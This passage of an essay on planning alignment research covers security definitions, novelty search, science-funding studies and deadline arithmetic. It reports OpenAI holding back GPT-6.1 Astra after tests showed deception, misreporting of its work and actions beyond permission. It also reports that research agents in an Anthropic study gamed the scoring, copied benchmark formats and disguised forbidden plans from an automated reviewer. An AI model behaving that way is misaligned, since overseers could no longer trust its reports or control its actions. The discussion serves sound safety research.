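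They connected this with a simple game. The eavesdropper picks two messages, somebody tosses a coin to choose which one to encrypt, and she guesses which it was. The method is secure if no practical strategy lets her guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. She can win every time against any method that always encrypts a given message the same way, including RSA in its original form, so designers had to build randomness into encryption. Mathematicians could then prove that a method was secure, given an assumption about which calculations are hard.

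The definition described an eavesdropper who only listens, so cryptographers later wrote stronger versions for attackers who send altered messages and watch how the receiver reacts. In 1998, an attack of this kind on the encryption used by websites showed why the stronger versions mattered.

Alignment researchers can take some encouragement from this, because useful work came before the definition and helped people see what the definition should be. But the example is a famous success, and fields that never found the definition they were looking for are much less well known. Cryptographers also had an easier target, because "learns nothing" translates naturally into probability, whereas nobody has an equivalent for "does what its users intend". They could also make several early mistakes without serious harm, because those mistakes exposed only imaginary card games.

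### A release decision based on failure tests

Companies already make expensive decisions without a definition of alignment. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not met its safety standards, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used external tools when this was unsafe.

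OpenAI could judge that its new model was not good enough by comparing two models on particular kinds of misbehaviour, without knowing what a perfectly aligned model would be like. The decision is decent evidence that such tests can affect what a company does, since OpenAI gave up a product launch. But the press accounts all draw on one *Wall Street Journal* report, and none gives a numerical threshold. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A company can easily lower its standard if outsiders don't know what it is.

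The case also shows how a single measure can mislead. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Jain said this persistence was difficult to balance against staying within limits. A planner who counted only completed tasks would have recorded GPT-6.1 Astra as an improvement.

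OpenAI's tests caught a model that misbehaved where its developers could see it. A model can also pass such tests by recognising them, so a failure is much better evidence than a pass.

### Ten failures and a score

Researchers can do a lot more about a failure once they can score it. The Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten failures that people already knew how to measure, including lying under pressure, revealing private information, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce each failure in small, openly available models.

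Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and saw the score on a shared leaderboard. The score on a benchmark was how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. For example, a method that raised a model from 60 to 80 percent had closed half of the gap.

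Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third has an ordinary average of 40 percent but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents could not succeed by neglecting a hard benchmark. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

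The best methods reduced all ten failures but did not eliminate any of them. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. When Chen and colleagues tested which parts of their system mattered, the complete system closed between 23 and 29 percent of the gap on sycophancy.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to each spend up to eight hours developing a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise their methods, while the people could not. Starting the agents from the human ideas did not improve their results. In a separate early test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude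 Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of all ten failures, close to the 72 percent of the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.

This is goal-directed planning under nearly ideal conditions, because the agents had clear criteria, a standard training procedure to improve, and feedback within an hour. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour.

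### How a proxy comes apart from its target

All ten scores are proxies. People want a model that doesn't lie to them, while the agents were raising its scores on a few tests of lying. Optimising a proxy can make it a worse measure of its target in several ways.

The simplest reason a best score can mislead is luck. If 150 methods are equally good and each score has a random error of about 2 points, the highest score will overestimate its method by about 5 points on average, because the top score usually reflects a lucky error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their results, since the agents' best method for a failure came from roughly 150 attempts. Some agents exploited the bias by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those were such resubmissions.

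This error grows slowly with more attempts. With 1,500 equally good methods instead of 150, the overestimate would be nearly 7 points. Testing the top-scoring method again on fresh data removes most of it.

A worse problem is that a model can learn to pass a test without learning the behaviour it measures. In ten of the flagged cases, the agent tried to create training examples that copied a benchmark's format, which could raise the score while leaving the model just as likely to lie in ordinary use. Testing the winning model again on the same benchmark would not reveal this, and further training could widen the gap between score and behaviour indefinitely. In eight cases, some of which overlap with the others, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the automated reviewer would approve it.

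Several precautions limited the damage. The agents never saw the test questions, a separate program did the scoring, and another AI read each method's code before it could run. Varied benchmarks seem to have mattered most, because methods optimised on a single benchmark did not generalise. Chen and colleagues also ran automated audits in which an AI held conversations with the model, but never used the results to choose a method. The audit results improved as the benchmark scores rose, so the proxy still tracked its target as far as the optimisation went.

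They caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs. Adding benchmarks would not help if they all had the same flaw. For example, a model that recognised every benchmark as a test could improve on all of them and still misbehave in use. For the larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that made a model more aware of being tested, but this check is only as reliable as their measure of that awareness. Blind audits set by a separate team provide a further check, because there is no known benchmark to prepare for.

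### Failures that nobody has specified

Chen and colleagues state that their agents have nothing to optimise without a benchmark. People chose the ten failures and the tests for them. Some dangerous failures may have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother measuring.

Some alignment problems may appear only when an AI works on something for days. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour to train and test, but far fewer when each takes a week. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

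One proposal is to build a tool that turns a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. This would shorten the time between noticing a problem and working on it, but somebody would still have to notice the problem, as Google DeepMind's researchers did when they read transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro's training.

Chen and colleagues also propose training a model on data from earlier generations of AI systems to predict failures in the next one. This might work well for problems that grow gradually from one generation to the next. But the training data would contain only failures people had already found, so the model would probably be least reliable at predicting the kind that are hardest to notice.

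## How should directed and exploratory work be combined?

Researchers usually have to find a failure by chance before anyone can write a test for it, so a field that works only toward known targets will miss some of its worst problems. But a field that needs results soon cannot have everyone doing exploratory work. Most funders therefore fund both kinds, and there is some evidence on what each produces and how to combine them.

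### A search that ignores its goal

A bold modern argument against working toward goals comes from the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who developed it from an experiment with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, and a program bred new networks from old ones over thousands of trials. One version of the program kept the networks whose robots finished nearest the exit. The other, called novelty search, ignored the exit and kept the networks whose robots finished where few others had.

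The harder maze had dead ends close to the exit, so robots that tried to get closer to it got stuck in them. The goal-seeking version found the exit in 3 runs out of 40, and novelty search found it in 39. In an easier maze both versions always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for the goal-seeking version.

Novelty search works here because a robot that keeps hitting the same wall soon runs out of new places to finish. To reach others, it has to learn to steer round walls and through gaps, which is also how it gets to the exit. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman argue that most great achievements depend on stepping stones that look nothing like the final result. Early computers needed vacuum tubes, for example, but nobody developed them to build a computer. Stanley and Lehman accept that goals work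 well for modest aims, where people can see the next step, but aligning a superintelligent AI is a more ambitious aim than that.

Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search can fail when the space is unbounded. When they opened the maze's outer wall, robots could keep finding new places by wandering across empty ground, and only about 5 of 100 runs reached the exit. Research is also unbounded, so purely exploratory work could drift in the same way. Lehman and Stanley also measured novelty by the robot's final position, which is what matters in a maze. Choosing which kind of novelty counts is a mild way of setting a goal. An alignment funder could do the same by paying for surprising findings about how models behave when nothing indicates that they are being monitored.

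A deadline is a bigger problem for exploratory work. The number of trials that novelty search needed varied enormously from run to run. It is easy to give a simulated robot another 50,000 attempts, but a research field with a few years left can't do the same.

### Freedom for star biologists

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, comes fairly close to running this experiment on people. It picks outstanding biologists, supports them for about five years at a time, and lets them change course whenever they like. The NIH's standard grant, by contrast, pays for a particular project, usually for three to five years, and is hard to renew after a failure.

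In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) studied 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. They compared them with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields but relied on other funders, mainly the NIH. They dropped people who had no reasonable counterpart in the other group, which left 69 institute scientists and 348 prize winners. They then gave extra weight to the prize winners who most resembled the institute's scientists.

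| Papers after appointment | Difference from similar prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the most-cited 5% | 55% more |
| Papers among the most-cited 1% | 97% more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's own worst earlier paper | About 35% more |

The estimate for the most-cited 1 percent of papers is imprecise, with a plausible range from about a quarter more to about three times as many. The extra flops suggest that the institute did not merely pick rising stars, who would be expected to have fewer. The scientists also moved further from their old topics. But Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that the institute's committee is good at spotting people who are about to try something new. The scientists also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than those with NIH grants.

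The two groups did about equally well for the first three years, and a gap opened only after four or five. This fits a theory by Gustavo Manso, who co-wrote the study. He argued that a funder who wants people to explore should tolerate early failure, reward long-term success, and expect slower and more variable results at first. The institute seems to do this. It ended 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review and 28 percent of the rest at the second, and a scientist's output clearly affected the decision only at the second.

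Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to ordinary scientists, and that the institute's detailed feedback takes eminent people a lot of time. Alignment funders could reasonably offer a few posts like these to researchers who have already done excellent work on alignment. They have much less reason to offer these posts to newcomers, since the institute waited until each scientist had had a big success independently of their supervisor.

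### The price of changing a scientist's direction

Funders who want more alignment research have to attract people from other work. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how willing biomedical scientists are to change topics, using NIH competitions that each set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic such as children's brain tumours. He compared each scientist's earlier papers with the competition's topic and looked at who applied.

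Scientists applied mainly when the topic was close to their existing work. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the closest 1 percent had roughly 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. Bigger budgets attracted more applicants, but the effect was small by comparison. Using this trade-off, Myers estimates in *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) that getting a scientist to change their work by 30 percent takes roughly $4 million in expected funding, more than any common NIH grant pays.

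Scientists who won the money published more, and on topics closer to what the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years.

In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied how well researchers' papers do when they move away from their earlier work. Across millions of papers, they compared the journals each paper cited with those its author had cited recently, and scored the change from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Of the papers closest to the author's earlier work, 7.4 percent were among the most-cited 5 percent in their field and year, compared with 2.2 percent of the papers that moved furthest. This penalty has grown over the past five decades, and there is a similar one for patents.

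Researchers may change topic because their old work was going badly, which would make moving look worse than it is. To account for this, Hill and colleagues studied outside shocks, such as the retraction of a paper a researcher had built on. Researchers whom these shocks pushed into new areas also faced a penalty. During the pandemic, papers on COVID-19 drew many citations, but those by researchers who had moved further from their earlier work drew fewer than the rest.

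The Unjournal commissioned several reviews of an earlier version of the study. Its *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) argues that the study does not sufficiently explore the benefits of moving, and that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain part of the pattern. The benefits of a distant move could appear only after years of learning, in papers that by then look close to the author's recent work.

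### Whom should alignment recruit?

Myers's results suggest recruiting first from neighbouring fields. A cryptographer who studies how to check an untrusted computer's answers, or an engineer who tests software for rare failures, can work on debate or proof-checking without changing much. The four-million-dollar price probably doesn't apply to them, or to a mathematician who needs only a salary, because biology laboratories have staff, animals and equipment tied to a topic. But grants of up to £1 million, like most of those from Britain's Alignment Project, will probably attract mostly people whose work is already close, so it makes sense for such a funder to describe its problems in the language of several neighbouring fields.

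Students may be better candidates for a change of direction than professors, since they have less to abandon. Myers also knew of no grant meant simply to let an established scientist change direction, which surprised him given the cost of doing so. Alignment has similar funding for people early in their careers, such as the MATS programme, which pays newcomers to work with an experienced researcher for a few months. An equivalent for a professor would have to last longer and also fund the laboratory.

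The penalty for moving is a reason both to be patient with recruits from distant fields and to recruit fewer of them. If a distant newcomer is a third as likely to write an important paper, the topic has to matter about three times as much for the move to be worthwhile. Many people in AI safety would say that it does. But the figure is based on citations, and the field might need a paper that only a handful of safety teams ever use.

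Recruits to a field also need colleagues in it. Gautheron (2023) studied 2,195 high-energy physicists between 2000 and 2019 and found that the effort of learning a new area influenced which areas they moved into. Physicists with more diverse collaborators changed their interests more, while those with more power or more stable positions changed less. These social ties mattered most for moves between distant areas. A programme that brings newcomers together with people in the field may therefore do more than one that only gives them money.

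### Running several approaches at once

A field has to decide whether all its researchers should work on the most promising idea. Richard Nelson gave the classic argument against concentrating on one idea in his 1961 paper *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts*. He pointed out that early estimates of a design's cost are poor but improve as work goes on, and that the early stages are usually the cheapest. It can therefore be cheaper to start several designs, wait until the estimates are good enough to compare, and finish only the best.

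Here is an example with invented numbers. Each design is expected to cost $100 million to finish, but the true cost is typically about $20 million above or below that. Developing a design far enough to learn its true cost costs $5 million.

| Designs taken to the review | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average saving from finishing the cheapest | $0 | $11m | $17m | $21m | $23m |
| Cost of the extra designs | $0 | $5m | $10m | $15m | $20m |
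| Net gain | $0 | $6m | $7m | $6m | $3m |

Three is the best number of designs in this example. If each review cost $12 million, a second design would cost more than it saved. If the reviews revealed nothing, extra designs would be a waste at any price. The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed could learn a lot from their reviews, but a test for hidden goals in an AI system may reveal much less.

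Trying several approaches also makes sense when people care less about cost than about whether anything works. If five independent approaches each have a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67 percent.

Alignment approaches are rarely independent, though. Five ways of auditing a model might all rely on the assumption that planted goals resemble accidental ones. Suppose this assumption has a 50 percent chance of being true, and each approach has a 40 percent chance of succeeding if it is true and none if it is false. Each approach still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 46 percent. Adding more approaches that share the assumption can never raise this figure above 50 percent.

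Replacing one of the five auditing methods with an unrelated approach that has the same 20 percent chance raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 46 to 55 percent. Even an unrelated approach with a 5 percent chance would add as much as the fifth auditing method. This is the best reason for a field under pressure to keep funding some work that most of its members think is unlikely to succeed. But a funder has to check what each approach assumes, since two teams with different methods and rival theories may still share the assumption that matters most.

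### Adding a deadline

These figures leave out time. Suppose each year there is a 25 percent chance that it becomes too late for the result to help, perhaps because somebody deploys a dangerous system first. Work that takes four years then has a 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent, chance of arriving in time.

| Years until the work pays off | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving in time, at 25% risk a year | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
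| Chance of arriving in time, at 10% risk a year | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |

If the deadline has a 25 percent chance of arriving each year, a four-year project has to be about 2.4 times as valuable as a one-year project to deserve the same money. At 10 percent a year, it needs to be only 1.4 times as valuable. Running approaches in parallel does little to reduce this risk, because they all face the same deadline. If the five independent approaches all take four years, the chance that at least one works and is finished in time is 21 percent at the 25 percent rate.

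Uncertainty about the deadline favours slow work. Suppose a planner thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or 40 percent. The average is 25 percent, but the chance that a four-year project finishes in time is 39 percent, compared with 32 percent if the risk were known to be 25 percent. For an eight-year project, the chance more than doubles, from 10 to 22 percent. Slow projects are useful almost entirely in cases where the risk turns out to be low, and planning around the average alone overlooks those cases. Someone who is sure that AI will become dangerous within three years should therefore ignore eight-year projects, but someone who merely thinks it likely should not.

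The calculation penalises slow work, whether or not it has a goal. The Howard Hughes scientists needed four or five years before their freedom showed in their results, so the calculation would count against copying that programme when time is short. It penalises a long chain of planned steps just as much. Reading a new model's transcripts to see what is odd about them is exploratory because it has no fixed target, but it takes a few weeks, so a short deadline barely affects it.

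### When AI does some of the research

If AI systems let researchers work twice as fast, a four-year project takes two years and its chance of finishing in time rises from 32 to 56 percent. But the same systems also speed up the development of more capable AI. If each year then carries two years' worth of risk, the project's chance falls back to 32 percent. AI helps only to the extent that it speeds up alignment research more than it brings the deadline forward.

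AI could even make things worse. Suppose it can do half of the project ten times as fast but can't help with the other half, which consists of people agreeing on what to measure. The project then takes 2.2 years. If the danger also approaches twice as fast, the project's chance of finishing in time falls to 28 percent.

AI agents currently help most with problems whose solutions can be scored, as Anthropic found when its agents beat human researchers' ideas on seven well-measured alignment failures. This suggests that people should leave more of that work to agents and spend their own time finding failures nobody has measured and writing tests for them. AI may also make some kinds of exploration easier. Novelty search succeeded because the robots could have tens of thousands of trials, and an agent that can run hundreds of small experiments brings research a little closer to that scale. Somebody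 would still have to decide which results matter.

A stronger version of the argument is to put off slow work altogether. If AI could do a four-year project in one year, starting two years from now, waiting would finish it a year sooner than starting today. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme partly took this view when it left its machine learning to companies. The argument is weaker for work that tells people whether they can trust an AI's research, since they would need the result before they could safely delegate the project. Starting now might also produce a half-finished theory that a capable AI system could build on.

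### Four ways of mixing

The simplest arrangement is separate budgets, with a fixed share for exploration that the people running the directed work can't use. The NIH does roughly this, with some grants for topics it requests and others for topics scientists propose. In an earlier version of Myers's study, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), the two kinds of grant appeared to have quite similar costs and benefits at the NIH's funding levels at the time. The published version is somewhat more favorable to requested topics, because the more productive scientists they attract may more than offset their extra cost.

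This is mild evidence that the NIH's split was not badly wrong, but it is not evidence of what the split should be in a field a thousandth of the size. A separate budget protects slow work from changes of fashion, though it can also protect work that should end. DARPA's researchers lacked this protection each time the agency switched between loose and strict management.

Another way to combine them is to allow exploration inside a directed programme. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH for money for three projects. The reviewers liked two and told him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammal cells. The NIH funded him anyway, and he put almost all his effort into the third project. When he applied again in 1984, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored their advice. The project won him a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize.

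He later called it a big gamble that would have ended his NIH funding if it had failed. We can't tell from one famous success how often such gambles succeed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes smaller gambles, allowing about two weeks to find out whether a direction is working. That limit is a matter of judgement, and nobody has compared it with two months or no limit.

Staged funding, in which many projects get a little money and a few of them get more, is closest to Nelson's idea and has the best evidence of the four. Azoulay and Li describe Sabrina Howell's study of the US Energy Department's grants to small companies. An early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital later and had a large effect on patents and revenue. Howell concluded that the money helped by paying for prototypes, which gave investors something to judge. The programme's second-stage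 awards, which are several times larger, seemed to achieve much less.

Funding research in stages works less well for something like a theory of goals, where the first stage may not produce anything to judge. Funders would then probably award the second round to whoever wrote the most persuasive report on the first.

The last way is to start with a plan and switch when the evidence changes, but the advice on this conflicts. Nelson's argument depends on dropping the weaker approaches once the funder can compare them. Manso's theory implies that people explore more if the funder promises not to drop them after poor early results, even when dropping them would be efficient at that point. He and Florian Ederer tested this in a laboratory, with people running a simulated business. People paid only for later results explored more. The threat of dismissal weakened this effect, and a guaranteed payment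 on dismissal restored some of it.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute mostly avoids the conflict by committing to scientists rather than projects. Its scientists can abandon an idea in a week without asking anyone, and if the institute doesn't renew them, it keeps paying for two years while they look for other funding. An alignment funder could do the same by reviewing approaches often and people rarely. Changing approaches would still be difficult, so a team will probably switch more successfully to a neighbouring approach than to a distant one.

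Nobody has studied how quickly funders should switch, in alignment or elsewhere. In the meantime, a funder could at least write down, before the work starts, what result would make it stop funding the work, and guarantee the team a year's salary if they find that result. Researchers are more likely to report such a result if they know they will still have a job.
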